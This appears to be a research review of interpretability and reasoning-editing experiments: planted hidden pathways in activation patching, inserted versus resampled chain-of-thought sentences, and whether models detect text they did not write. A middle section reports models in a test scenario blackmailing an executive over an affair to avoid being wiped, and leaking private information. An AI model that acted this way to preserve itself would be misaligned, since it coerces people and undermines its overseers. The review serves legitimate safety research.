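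In an existing DAS experiment on a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced divergence without reducing the accuracy of the patches. A modified penalty, tested only on small artificial networks, reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, also without reducing accuracy. It also helped when the researchers trained the alignment on one group of classes and applied it to another. Across 30 training runs, divergence during training explained 73 percent of the variation in accuracy on the new group.

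The penalty reduces both harmless and harmful divergence. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller divergence can still activate a hidden pathway, and that they have no general method for telling the two kinds apart.

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for studying reward models, turns the distinction into an automatic check. It flags a patched activation that lies far from natural ones, then labels it "harmless" if the effect is small and "pernicious" if the effect is large. But a large effect can also come from the network's normal mechanism, so the "pernicious" label is only a reason to look more closely.

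### A dispute over illusions

Researchers had already argued about hidden pathways in activation patching. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that patching along a single direction can mislead researchers. They combined two directions. Activations along the first differ between the two prompts, but later layers ignore them. Activations along the second can change the output but normally stay constant. Patching along the combined direction carries the difference from the first into the second, so the output changes as if the researcher had found the feature the model uses.

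Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". They applied the proposed test, which compares a patch with a version restricted to the part that can affect the next layer, to a tiny network in which one unit obviously carries the signal. The restricted version kept only 20 percent of the effect, so the test would have rejected the correct answer. They also doubted the evidence from GPT-2. The suspect patches produced the intended answer at most 4.2 percent of the time, on a task the model solves 91.6 percent of the time, and Wu and colleagues took this as a failure to find anything.

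Researchers could not easily tell how often such pathways misled them, because nobody knew which successful patches in a real model had worked for the wrong reason.

### Planting the wrong mechanism

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, created cases with known answers by adding hidden pathways to four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. The models did two simple tasks, choosing "is" or "are" to match a noun and choosing "he" or "she" to match a person. The output of each planted unit is

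max(0, u·x − b)

Here x is the activity reaching the unit, u is a chosen direction, and u·x measures the activity along it. The threshold b is slightly above the highest value of u·x on any prompt in the benchmark, so the unit is inactive on all of those prompts and the models' answers stay the same. Only an intervention that pushes activity beyond its usual range can activate the unit.

Liu and Chen then scored each intervention with the planted pathways on and with them off. If an intervention produced the intended answer but the answer flipped when the pathways were off, they labeled it a success through the wrong mechanism. The study covered about 1.4 million interventions, including some on models without planted pathways.

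Some planted pathways can be detected by looking at units individually, because at least one unit is active outside its natural range. The "in-range" pathways are harder to detect. They act through 128 existing units that each stay within their natural range, so only the combination of activations is unnatural.

The main detector, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, reruns the model while keeping later units' activations within the ranges seen in natural runs with the same answer. If much of the support for the answer disappears, the answer depended on activations outside those ranges. A variant first moves the later activations toward similar ones from natural runs, so it can also detect unusual combinations of activations.

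The table gives the range of scores across models and tasks. Each score is the chance that a detector ranks a random wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a random genuine one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Detector | Pathways visible in single units | In-range pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from natural activations (nearest neighbor or local fit) | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
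| Holding later units to natural ranges | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Moving later activity toward natural activity first | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance often did worse than guessing because patches that worked for the wrong reason tended to look more natural than genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, typical-looking change alter the answer, while a genuine success often needs a larger change. The main detector did well on the visible pathways, but they call those cases a sanity check because it tests for exactly the kind of activity they planted. The in-range cases remain unsolved. For one model on the pronoun task, no detector was reliably better than guessing.

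These results weaken a common defense of patching, which is that patched activations stay close to the originals. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence (2026)* reports a cosine similarity above 0.99 between the two in the model Gemma 3, but this would not rule out a hidden pathway. The paper's control is better evidence. Patches at the next position in the text shifted the activations about as much but did not have the same effect on the model's stated confidence. If the effect came from a general disturbance, it should have shown up at both positions.

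Liu and Chen also found that methods that search for effective patches tend to find the hidden pathways. When they trained DAS on models with visible pathways, 81 to 100 percent of its successes on the pronoun task came mainly through those pathways. In GPT-2, a penalty on unnatural activity in later layers cut that share from nearly all to under 5 percent. But when they kept the penalty and also barred DAS from the directions that carry the genuine signal, nearly all of its remaining successes on the task still came through visible planted pathways.

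The planted pathways don't show how common natural ones are. In unmodified models, at most 0.8 percent of successes with standard methods relied heavily on unusual activity in single units. This low rate is reassuring about standard patches on these simple tasks, but the same check caught at most 2.6 percent of the wrong-mechanism successes that used in-range pathways. The exception to the low rate was a restricted form of DAS in Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30 percent of successes on the "is" or "are" task looked suspicious. Liu and Chen call these candidates because nobody knows the true mechanism.

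### What carries over to plans

Splicing two natural plans is the text version of the circle example. Suppose a coding agent has one plan to write a failing test, patch the code and rerun the test, and another to trigger the bug with a sample file, patch the code and open the sample file again. In a plan that joins the start of the first to the end of the second, the agent reopens a file it never used. Each step is ordinary, but a planner is unlikely to put them together.

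The condition for safe swaps also applies to plans. If plans have fixed slots for their steps, every splice is natural only if each version of a step can occur with every version of the other steps. "Add a line to the changelog" could probably move between most bug-fix plans without trouble, but a step that names a test or a file from an earlier step could not.

A rewording is harmless if it leaves the executor's behavior unchanged. As with patches, the tester can show this only for the tasks they tried. For example, "check the fix" and "run the tests" may lead to the same actions in most projects but to different actions in a project that has no tests.

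An edit to a plan is pernicious when it triggers error repair or suspicion and the tester mistakes that reaction for the executor's normal use of the plan. As with activation patching, whether the reaction does harm depends on what the tester is claiming, since some testers want to study repair itself.

Liu and Chen's results suggest that testers should examine what the executor does between reading an edited plan and finishing the task, and not rely only on how natural the plan looks. If the executor spends several steps searching for a missing file, and never does so in ordinary runs with the same outcome, the edit has probably triggered repair. Testers who try many edits and report the one with the largest effect should be especially careful, because this selection may favor edits that cause unusual reactions.

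### Where the analogy is weak

Editing a plan changes the model's input, while patching changes an internal state directly. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) study steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's activations. They prove, under assumptions that cover typical trained models, that a steered state almost surely matches no state a prompt could produce. The possible prompts can be listed one by one, so the states they produce make up a negligible part of a continuous space, and a steered state almost always falls outside that part. Even if someone chooses the direction to force a match at one position in the text, the match almost surely fails at the next.

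An edited plan can't produce an unreachable state in this sense, because the executor reads the plan as text and computes every activation itself. A user could also send the same plan, so the result has a practical meaning that a result from a patched state may lack. But reachability is a low standard, since even a page of random characters produces reachable states. The theorem also concerns exact matches, and a state that no prompt produces exactly could still be close to one that a prompt does produce.

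Executors also train on text by many people, including incomplete instructions, contradictory lists and documents pasted together from several sources, whereas the later layers of a network get no comparable training on patched activations. A spliced plan may therefore be rare for its task but still resemble text the executor has learned to handle, so a breakdown is less likely than the circle example suggests. Repair is more likely, however, because a model that has learned from faulty instructions may also have learned to correct them. In that case the pathway isn't hidden, because the executor uses it whenever a real user leaves something out. It misleads only a tester who wants to know about complete plans.

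Finally, testers can estimate the probability of a plan directly. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the text before it, so the log probability of a whole plan is a sum:

log P(plan | task) = Σ log P(tokenᵢ | task, earlier tokens)

Researchers have no such formula for activations, so they use substitutes such as the distance to the nearest natural example. A tester with access to the planner's token probabilities can score an edited plan and compare it with plans of similar length that the planner wrote for the same task. The probabilities of individual tokens may also show where a spliced plan becomes unlikely.

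The score measures how probable a plan is for the planner, but the executor may usually receive plans from another source. A plan can also score low only because it contains an unusual file name or phrase that doesn't affect the executor. Even a fairly probable plan can have a single missing reference that makes the executor search for a file.

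## Experiments that compare inserted text with resampled text

Macar and colleagues made the most direct comparison of manual edits with resampled alternatives. They added sentences to language models' reasoning, some taken from outside and some resampled from the model itself, and measured how often the model's final decision changed. The resampled sentences had much larger effects. But the experiments concern a model's own reasoning, not plans handed to an executor, and other results, several from the same paper, leave it unclear how much of the difference comes from the outside sentences being unnatural.

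### Blackmail and whistleblowing

Macar and colleagues adapted the blackmail scenario from earlier research at Anthropic. The model plays Alex, an AI assistant that handles email at a fictional consulting firm. Alex learns from the emails that a new chief technology officer plans to wipe it at 5 p.m. that day and is having an affair. Alex's instructions in the prompt are to answer the urgent messages without waiting for confirmation.

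The researchers ran four publicly available reasoning models on this scenario and collected from each 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, sorted the responses into six categories, from explicit blackmail to acceptance of the shutdown.

The other scenario concerns whistleblowing, which the researchers' rubric describes as bypassing the person responsible for the shutdown and reporting their misconduct to a higher authority or to someone affected by it, such as a spouse. In both scenarios the model may expose private information, and the researchers tested whether one sentence in its reasoning could deter the model from doing so.

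### Where the sentences came from

Each sentence expressed one of six meanings: an alternative, a possible consequence, doubt, an ethical concern, a pause, or a question about the current approach. The off-policy sentences came from three sources:

- The researchers wrote some by hand to discourage blackmail.
- They took some from other models' reasoning.
- They took some from the same model's reasoning in a different run.

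To get on-policy sentences, the researchers followed these steps:

1. Keep the model's reasoning up to a chosen point.
2. Have the model generate a batch of candidates for the next sentence.
3. Convert the candidates into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and use cosine similarity to find those close to the wanted meaning.
4. Add one of those sentences and let the model continue.

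The researchers used the five positions in each chain where earlier resampling had shown the largest effect on the outcome. They later repeated the test at random positions and found a similar pattern.

### Effects on the decision and on the next few words

Sentences from all three off-policy sources had small effects on the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing, most of them close to zero. Resampled sentences had larger effects, usually in the intended direction. At best, they eliminated the behavior entirely for some targets, but their average effect was smaller.

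Macar and colleagues also compared the 128 characters before each sentence with the 128 characters after it and sorted the results into three groups. "No effect" means the model continued as if the sentence were not there, "acknowledged" means it referred to the sentence but continued in the same direction, and "plan shift" means it changed direction.

| Scenario and response | Handwritten | Another model | Same model, other context | Resampled |
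|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail: no effect | 24.5% | 26.1% | 27.6% | 11.4% |
| Blackmail: acknowledged | 10.7% | 9.7% | 10.3% | 21.1% |
| Blackmail: plan shift | 64.7% | 64.2% | 62.0% | 67.4% |
| Whistleblowing: no effect | 14.0% | 25.7% | 17.8% | 7.1% |
| Whistleblowing: acknowledged | 7.5% | 3.8% | 4.5% | 5.5% |
| Whistleblowing: plan shift | 78.5% | 70.5% | 77.8% | 87.4% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored 24.5 percent of handwritten sentences and 11.4 percent of resampled ones. But it shifted its plan at similar rates, after 64.7 percent of handwritten sentences and 67.4 percent of resampled ones. Most of the difference is that the model more often acknowledged resampled sentences and then carried on as before. The table therefore doesn't explain why resampled sentences reduced blackmail so much more.

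Part of the explanation may be that 128 characters is only about 20 words, so the label doesn't show whether the model later returned to its original plan. A plan shift can also go in any direction. In one published example, after a handwritten sentence expressing doubt about whether this was really the right approach, the model stopped thinking about the officer's passcode and considered using his affair against him instead. This counts as a plan shift, although it moved the model toward the behavior that the sentence should have discouraged.

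The labels are also rough. Two of the published examples add the same resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative", after the same reasoning, where the model had guessed that the officer's lover might have his passcode. The model dropped the passcode idea in both continuations. In the one labeled "no effect" it turned to a colleague's email, and in the one labeled "plan shift" it considered writing to the board.

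### Where the pattern breaks

Macar and colleagues repeated the test on MATH, a collection of mathematics problems, where the models ignored resampled sentences most often. These sentences had no effect 32.3 percent of the time, compared with 9.2 percent for handwritten ones. Handwritten sentences also led to plan shifts more often, 64.7 percent of the time compared with 55.1 percent for resampled ones. The researchers suggest that a correction in mathematics depends less on context than a remark about strategy does. For example, "Check the calculation" is reasonable advice almost anywhere in a solution.

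On a separate scale from 0 to 5, however, resampled sentences had the largest average effect on MATH, at 3.84 compared with 3.49 for handwritten ones. If the 32.3 percent with no effect had scored 0, the average could not have exceeded 0.677 × 5, or about 3.4, even if every other sentence had scored 5. So either the average leaves out those cases or the scale measures something different from the labels. The scale compares the meaning of the text before and after the sentence, which could change a good deal in ordinary reasoning without any intervention.

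In the abstract of the conference version, Macar and colleagues claim small and unstable effects only for decision-making tasks, and the MATH results support that limit.

Macar and colleagues also tested whether inserted sentences would do as well as resampled ones if they were more probable. They gave an agent access to the model's log probabilities so that it could write sentences without very unlikely wording. These sentences still did worse. The researchers conclude that matching the model's distribution matters more than the raw probability of the words. Screening edited plans by log probability may therefore not be enough, because a plan could pass the screen and still get a different response from a natural one. But the result would also be expected if low probability weren't the main problem, since a sentence like "But I'm not sure" is likely enough in most reasoning yet gives the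 model little reason to change what it does.

Off-policy text had a large effect in the paper's transplant experiment, which gave the model reasoning written under a misleading hint but left out the hint. This reasoning was off-policy because it came from a different context. It still gradually moved the model toward the hinted answer, and the model did not immediately backtrack. The experiment used 40 questions on which the hint had raised the share of hinted answers by more than 10 percentage points.

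A follow-up, *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, gave the same passages to two smaller models. The table shows how often each model chose the hinted answer when given none of the reasoning and when given all of it.

| Model that continued the reasoning | Questions | No transplanted reasoning | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original 14-billion-parameter model | 28 | 30.3% | 99.3% |
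| A 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family | 36 | 28.7% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, from a different family | 36 | 30.6% | 77.1% |

Another model's reasoning therefore changed many answers, even when the two models came from different families. The figures for complete passages overstate this effect, because by then the reasoning has usually reached its conclusion and the model only has to repeat it. The gradual rise as more of a passage is inserted is better evidence of the effect.

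Qwen3-1.7B resisted transplanted reasoning when it conflicted with the answers the model tended to give on its own. On seven questions, it mostly rejected the hinted reasoning but followed correct reasoning from the larger model about 98 percent of the time. Without transplanted text, it chose the hinted answer to these questions only 1 percent of the time. On six other questions, it followed the hinted reasoning and resisted the correct reasoning, and it had rarely chosen the correct answer to these by itself. All of these passages were equally foreign to Qwen3-1.7B, so their foreignness can't explain the difference.

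### Does unnaturalness explain the gap?

A language model's next words depend on the text before them, regardless of who wrote it. If a researcher typed the exact sentence the model was about to generate, the possible continuations would have the same probabilities as if the model had generated it. The insertion experiment therefore compares two sets of sentences, which can differ in more ways than how natural they are.

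The published examples differ in content and in how well they fit. One sentence from another model, "But I'm not sure", came after a statement that only the officer could start the wipe and that he needed his passcode. The model had just read this in an email, so it had little reason to be unsure. The resampled sentence "However, that's speculative" is a good objection to the guess that came before it. A human reader would also take more notice of the objection, even without suspecting that anyone had tampered with the text.

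The similarity filter doesn't remove this difference. Among sentences about consequences, a handwritten example is about the potential consequences of an action, while the resampled example, "Is there an action required for that?", is about whether a news bulletin needs a reply. Two sentences can be close enough in meaning to pass the filter and still lead the model to reason about different things.

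Resampling may also favor chains in which the model is easy to sway. If the model never produces a sentence of doubt at a given point in its reasoning, no candidate passes the filter there. The resampled results then come only from points where the model already tended to produce such sentences, while a handwritten sentence can be inserted at any point.

In slides for a talk, Macar and colleagues say that models ignore or overwrite off-policy text as "not me" or "not relevant". The first explanation is that the text doesn't resemble the model's own writing, and the second is that it doesn't bear on the current thought. The experiment wasn't designed to separate the two, but its results suggest that poor fit mattered more than a foreign style. In both scenarios, the model ignored sentences from its own other runs slightly more often than handwritten ones, even though the sentences from its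 other runs were in its own style.

The effect of an inserted sentence also depends on its meaning. When Macar and colleagues inserted sentences about self-preservation, neither the resampled nor the off-policy versions had much effect on the rate of blackmail, so being on-policy evidently isn't enough to make a sentence influential.

There is better evidence that some edits change how a model uses its reasoning. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, add pairs of three-digit numbers step by step. When they changed one digit in a step, the next number changed to match 39.3 percent of the time, on average across the steps. When the model could continue freely, it explicitly corrected the error in 73.3 percent of the 60 continuations the researchers labeled by hand.

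Kang and colleagues then made the same kind of change at different layers inside the network rather than in the text. In the step that adds the tens, the model mostly followed the altered number if the change came in layers 5 to 19, but mostly gave the original result if it came earlier or later. They suggest that the early layers check the reasoning for problems, so a change made after that check has more influence. If so, the model ordinarily relied on that number more than the text edits indicated.

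But the altered digits were wrong, so these results show a model repairing errors. They don't show that it would discount a true and relevant sentence just because someone else wrote it. The pattern was also weaker for most other steps, and patching the middle layers can itself produce unnatural states.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tried to change the form of the reasoning without changing its meaning. They used nine open models and problems that all of them had solved correctly. At five points in each chain they made one of seven edits, then had the model continue eight times. In one edit, another model paraphrased all the reasoning so far. The researchers compared 100 paraphrases with the originals by hand to check that the meaning had survived.

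The paraphrases caused the most consistent drop in accuracy of all the edits, though the models still usually reached the right answer. In unedited reasoning, 15.3 percent of sentences expressed doubt about what came before. After a paraphrase only 7.6 percent did, and seven of the nine models then wrote shorter reasoning. Adding a single correct step from a different model did little harm. In one example the model wrote "Wait", checked the step and accepted it.

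So the form of a text can matter even when its stated facts stay the same. The paraphrases had removed hesitations, and the models continued in the same confident style instead of treating the text as foreign, which is almost the opposite of error correction. The paraphrases may also have changed the meaning. "Maybe there's a simpler way" adds no fact to a solution, but it is a cue to look for one.

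In a further test on logic problems, von Recum and colleagues added the word "Wait" after each edit. When the edit had replaced an early step with the start of an unrelated chain of thought, the share of problems that the models usually solved rose by 20.5 percentage points with the added word. They did not resample the word, but it suited reasoning that had just gone off topic.

Macar and colleagues' results therefore support the narrower conclusion that inserting isolated remarks from elsewhere is a poor way to measure how much a model's own remarks affect its decisions. They don't show how much of the gap between inserted and resampled text comes from the inserted text being unnatural. Measuring that would require controls that vary a sentence's content and naturalness separately.

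### When fixed text changed behavior more

Other researchers tried to reduce blackmail in a similar scenario with DeepSeek R1 and got nearly the opposite ranking. They compared three ways of editing the reasoning while the model was writing it. The first replaced words that tend to accompany threats with fixed text. The second inserted the same text at random positions, about once in every tenth of the reasoning. The third targeted the same words as the first, but had the model regenerate from just before them, up to ten times, until they no longer appeared.

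Inserting fixed text at random positions reduced blackmail the most. Regeneration had little effect, however many interventions the researchers allowed. The results were similar when they changed how often they made the random insertions, and the methods ranked in broadly the same order in most of their other settings.

Both studies call their alternative on-policy resampling, but used it for different purposes. Macar and colleagues kept sentences with a wanted meaning, such as doubt. The DeepSeek R1 experiments rejected text containing an unwanted phrase and accepted whatever came instead. A model that is going to make a threat can easily word it differently.

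Selecting and removing also have different effects when a meaning and its wording match perfectly. Let r be the rate of blackmail from some point in the reasoning. Suppose an unwanted phrase comes next with probability p, and the rate is r₁ after the phrase and r₀ otherwise. Then r = p·r₁ + (1 − p)·r₀, and removing the phrase changes the rate by

r₀ − r = −p × (r₁ − r₀)

Now suppose that a wanted meaning comes next with probability q, and that the rate is s₁ after it and s₀ otherwise. Selecting that meaning changes the rate by

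s₁ − r = (1 − q) × (s₁ − s₀)

If the phrase and the meaning are both rare at that point, p and q are small. Removing the phrase then changes little, because the model would usually have written something else. Selecting the meaning, however, can have almost its full effect.

For example, suppose the rate of blackmail is 60 percent. The model writes a threatening phrase next 20 percent of the time, and the rate is 80 percent after that phrase and 55 percent otherwise, so removing the phrase lowers the rate from 60 to 55 percent. The model writes a specific doubt next only 5 percent of the time, but the rate after it is 10 percent, so selecting the doubt lowers the rate from 60 to 10 percent. Both cases use only sentences that the model would write.

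Particular phrases seem to appear largely by chance at any given point. In the DeepSeek R1 experiments, most removals needed only one or two attempts. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar finding for behaviors such as reflecting on a result or switching strategy. The study used keywords to find 541 places where a model seemed to show such a behavior, then ran the model again from the same text. The behavior did not recur in 93.3 percent of cases.

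Macar and colleagues had also found that removing a sentence once isn't enough. They measured a sentence's importance by the difference between the model's outcomes with and without it:

importance = D_KL[ p(outcome | content absent) ‖ p(outcome | sentence present) ]

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and equals 0 if they are the same. When the researchers only required the next sentence to differ, all kinds of sentences looked about equally important. But the missing idea often came back later, so the researchers counted how many times they had to resample before it no longer did, which they call resilience. They then recalculated importance using only runs in which the idea never returned, and sentences that laid out a plan scored higher than other kinds. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after roughly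 one to four rounds of resampling, and their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003.

This explains why regeneration was weak in one study and strong in the other, but it doesn't fully reconcile them. Handwritten sentences had almost no effect in Macar and colleagues' study, while fixed text changed the model's decisions in the other. That study inserted text repeatedly throughout the reasoning, whereas Macar and colleagues measured the effect of single sentences. The number of insertions may account for some of the difference, and so may the wording. Text that a model would not have written can still change its decision, so off-policy text doesn't always have small effects.

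### Longer passages from elsewhere

In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2026) tested 15 open-weight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on longer foreign passages. Their recoverability test starts with a problem the model can solve. They cut off the model's reasoning at some point and add the first fifth of its reasoning about a different question. The model counts as recovering if it returns to the original problem and solves it.

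On mathematics problems that all 15 models had solved in eight out of eight attempts, the models recovered from the inserted passages 74.9 percent of the time on average. On coding problems, the average was 59.1 percent. The passages came from the same model in another context, as did one set of sentences in Macar and colleagues' experiment. A single sentence had almost no effect in that experiment, but these longer passages, each with its own topic, derailed about a quarter of the mathematics solutions.

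Recovery rates varied widely between models, and more capable models didn't consistently recover more often. AM-Thinking-32B had the highest average score on the mathematics benchmarks, 82.6 percent, but recovered 33.4 percent of the time. Qwen3-1.7B scored 59.9 percent and recovered 98.4 percent of the time. How one model treats text it didn't write is therefore weak evidence of how another model will treat it.

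Models recovered least often when the passage came at the very start, before any of their own reasoning. Li and Goyal suspected that models need to restate the question before they can return to it. When Li and Goyal kept the opening paragraph of the original reasoning, every model except AM-Thinking-32B and LIMO-32B recovered more than 83.5 percent of the time on average. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) placed an unhelpful thought at the start of the reasoning, the position where Li and Goyal saw the least recovery, and left the reasoning open so that the model could change course.

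Li and Goyal's guidability test does the reverse. It starts a model's reasoning with part of a correct solution from a stronger model, on problems that the model solves at most once in eight attempts. On a set of mathematics problems shared by all ten models tested, none solved more than 9.2 percent. On problems chosen separately for each model, the average was 26.7 percent, but 18.6 percent of the guiding passages already contained the correct answer. Models sometimes rejected that answer and gave a wrong one. Guidance from the model that had generated their training examples didn't help more than guidance from others, although its style should have been more familiar. The models did better on coding problems, where the best solved 47.3 percent of the shared set.

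The models could rarely solve these mathematics problems, and a good opening doesn't help a model that can't do the remaining steps, so a tendency to discount foreign text doesn't fully explain the low scores. The two tests show that foreign reasoning can influence a model too much when it misleads and too little when it helps. A tester therefore can't correct for this by assuming that models always underuse inserted text.

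### From reasoning text to plans

All these experiments changed text where a model writes its own reasoning. Whether the results apply to plans depends first on why the off-policy sentences had weak effects. If models discount sentences they recognize as not their own, the result probably won't carry over to an executor that normally receives its plans from someone else. It could well carry over if models discount sentences that fit poorly, because a step unrelated to the rest of a plan is conspicuous whoever wrote it. The evidence using sentences from the same model's other runs favors this second explanation, but only in two scenarios. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) also found that models were only modestly accurate at noticing changes to their reasoning.

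The effect would also have to last. An inserted sentence affects the words immediately after it, whereas an executor may reach step 4 of a plan only after it has read files, run commands and received error messages. By then, a small difference in how it first read the plan could have disappeared, or could have grown if the executor started treating the plan as unreliable early on.

A model's reasoning can also conflict with its instructions. In the robot-control experiments in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, the robot succeeded only 11.5 percent of the time when the researchers corrupted the instruction and let the model reason from it. When they kept the corrupted instruction but inserted the reasoning that belonged to the correct one, success rose to 59.3 percent. Inserted reasoning can therefore change actions as well as answers. But success was still 38 percentage points below the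 rate with nothing corrupted, and the researchers had predicted a shortfall of only 5 to 15 points. The instruction evidently still influenced the robot's actions independently of the inserted reasoning. An edited plan normally reaches the executor as an instruction, and the executor can still reason about it before acting. An experiment that edits the reasoning directly skips that stage, in which an executor might notice a missing step and restore it.

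A resampled plan has to differ from the original in the way the tester intends. A tester who follows the DeepSeek R1 experiments and rejects any plan containing the word "reproduce" may keep plans that ask for the same step in other words. Selecting plans by their meaning, as Macar and colleagues did with sentences, makes that mistake less likely.

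## Whether models recognize and react to text they did not write

A model might discount inserted text because it can tell that it didn't write it. In experiments from 2026, some models could pick out inserted text when asked, and many behaved differently after it, but the two didn't reliably go together. Most of this evidence concerns text in the model's own turn, so it applies to some plans much more than to others. The results partly contradict a common assumption among researchers who edit reasoning, that models can't recognize inserted text. For example, *Unreliable narrators*, an explainer from the Canadian AI institute Amii, says that the tests by Lanham and colleagues work because a model restarted from altered reasoning can't distinguish that text from its own.

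### A test built on harmless preferences

If a model refuses to continue a transcript in which it seems to be plotting to seize power, it may have recognized that the words aren't its own, or it may object to their content. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this ambiguity by using choices with nothing at stake, such as tea or coffee. GPT-5 wrote 1,527 of these questions and seven paraphrases of each. For each model they tested, the researchers kept only the questions on which it made the same choice all seven times, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5.

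They then inserted text that argued for one of the two options. It went in one of three places:

- In the reasoning, where a passage leaned toward one option and broke off in the middle of a sentence.
- At the start of the answer, where about 25 words committed the model to an option and also broke off.
- In an earlier turn, where a complete reply chose an option, after which the user asked for one final answer.

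In the main experiment, the tested model had written the inserted text under instructions to argue for an assigned option. The text was therefore close to the model's own style, even when the assigned option was not the model's own choice.

Wang and colleagues measured detection and resistance. A model detects an insertion if, when asked afterwards, it says that some of its earlier text was not its own. It had to answer without reasoning first. A model resists if its final choice differs from the one the inserted text argued for. It can resist without giving any sign that it suspects tampering.

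They scored detection by balanced accuracy, which is the average of two rates:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of inserted text flagged + share of untouched text accepted)

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 67.6 percent at detecting inserted reasoning that opposed its usual choice, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Because it never flagged untouched text, this score means that it flagged about 35 percent of the altered reasoning (2 × 67.6 − 100). It resisted 48.6 percent of the altered reasoning. It also flagged about 35 percent of altered answers, but only 9 percent of altered earlier replies.

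### Resisting without detecting

Detection and resistance were almost uncorrelated across all the models, places and directions of argument (r = 0.08). This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because four of the eight models almost never flagged anything, and a measure that barely varies can't correlate strongly with another. Opus 4.5's individual responses are more informative, and the table shows how often detection or resistance occurred without the other.

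| Where the text was inserted | Resisted but did not flag | Flagged but did not resist |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 25% | 11% |
| Start of the answer | 12% | 28% |
| Earlier reply | 28% | 4% |

For altered reasoning, these figures imply that Opus 4.5 both flagged and resisted about 24 percent of the passages. It resisted roughly two-thirds of the passages it flagged and fewer than two-fifths of the others. The measures are related in this case, but it isn't clear that noticing the text led the model to resist it, because the question about tampering came after the model had answered. In one example, the inserted reasoning favored saltwater, but Opus 4.5 answered freshwater and then cited the contradiction as evidence of tampering, so its resistance helped it detect the insertion.

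Resistance was also often quiet. Another model sorted 596 of Opus 4.5's resisting responses by how they departed from the inserted text. In 62.6 percent, Opus 4.5 used a phrase such as "actually" or "on reflection" before changing direction. In 40.3 percent it just gave its usual answer. Only 26.7 percent contained an explicit correction, and some of those treated the inserted text as the model's own mistake. After an inserted reply in favor of open-plan offices, for example, Opus 4.5 chose a private nook and explained that its first answer had "leaned toward what sounds good socially". (These labels are rough. The sorting model was told never to combine the first two, but they add up to more than 100 percent.)

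The gap between the measures widened when Wang and colleagues repeated the test with 331 higher-stakes items about ethics and matters such as seeking power. Opus 4.5 resisted 86.8 percent of the altered reasoning, but its balanced accuracy at detecting the alterations fell to 52.7 percent, close to guessing. When it resisted, it almost never denied writing the inserted text and instead attributed it to a leading question or to overthinking.

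A tester who reads only an agent's comments would therefore miss most of these reactions. An agent can also react by reasoning for longer, without mentioning the change. Von Recum and colleagues found that inserting noise into a model's reasoning could lengthen that reasoning by more than 200 percent, even though the model usually recovered.

### Style and preference

To find out what the model was responding to, Wang and colleagues had other models rephrase the inserted text while keeping its position and arguments. Rephrasing multiplied Opus 4.5's odds of detection (the chance that it flags the text divided by the chance that it doesn't) by 4.7. At that ratio, a model that flagged 10 percent of the original passages would flag about 34 percent of the rephrased ones. The odds rose by a factor of 5.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 22.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5. But rephrasing made no difference for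 Gemini 3 Flash, the only other model that detected insertions better than chance, so style may matter only for the Claude models.

Rephrasing had almost no effect on resistance. Conflict between the text and the model's preference multiplied the odds of resistance by 6.5 to 32 across the eight models, but had a much smaller effect on detection for the Claude models.

Part of the effect on resistance follows from the definition of resistance. A model counts as resisting if it chooses a different option from the one the text was leading to. If the text argues for the option the model always picks, the model can resist only by picking something else, which is unlikely. The finding about style is more informative, because a style unlike the model's own could have increased resistance under this definition.

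Another result suggests that resistance is mostly a return to habit. When Wang and colleagues included questions on which Opus 4.5 had been less consistent, the model resisted more often when its preference was more consistent, while detection stayed about the same. They acknowledge that, without looking inside the models, they can't fully separate the effect of recognizing foreign text from the effect of habit.

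How often a model flags foreign text also depends on how foreign the text is. Gemma 3 27B flagged almost nothing in the main experiment. Among passages rewritten in a distinctive style, it flagged 1 percent of those in capital letters with exclamation marks, 33.3 percent of those in pirate dialect, and 95.7 percent of those in the cutesy internet style "uwu". A model that rarely detects ordinary edits may therefore still detect cruder ones. DeepSeek V3, however, accepted every pirate passage as its own.

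### What the detection score includes

The 67.6 percent score may partly reflect how the researchers inserted the reasoning. They couldn't place text in Opus 4.5's hidden reasoning, so they put it in the visible reply, inside a tag that marks a thinking block. Opus 4.5 rarely writes such a block when answering a casual question. When it explained why it had flagged altered reasoning, it cited an odd structure 97 percent of the time, nearly always meaning this tag. The tag probably isn't the whole explanation, because the untouched responses published for this condition contain the same kind of block and Opus 4.5 flagged no untouched responses. Still, the score is poor evidence of how well Opus 4.5 would detect changes to its hidden reasoning.

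In the other two conditions, the model mostly cited style. It also cited a contradiction between its two replies for about half of the altered earlier replies it flagged.

Detection also depends on how the model is asked. In the standard question, the researchers explained that someone might have tampered with the conversation. When they asked only whether the model had written every word, it detected less tampering. When they let it reason before answering, its balanced accuracy on altered reasoning reached 96 percent, compared with 72 percent for the standard question in the same comparison. The low figures are therefore closer to a minimum than a maximum for what the model can detect.

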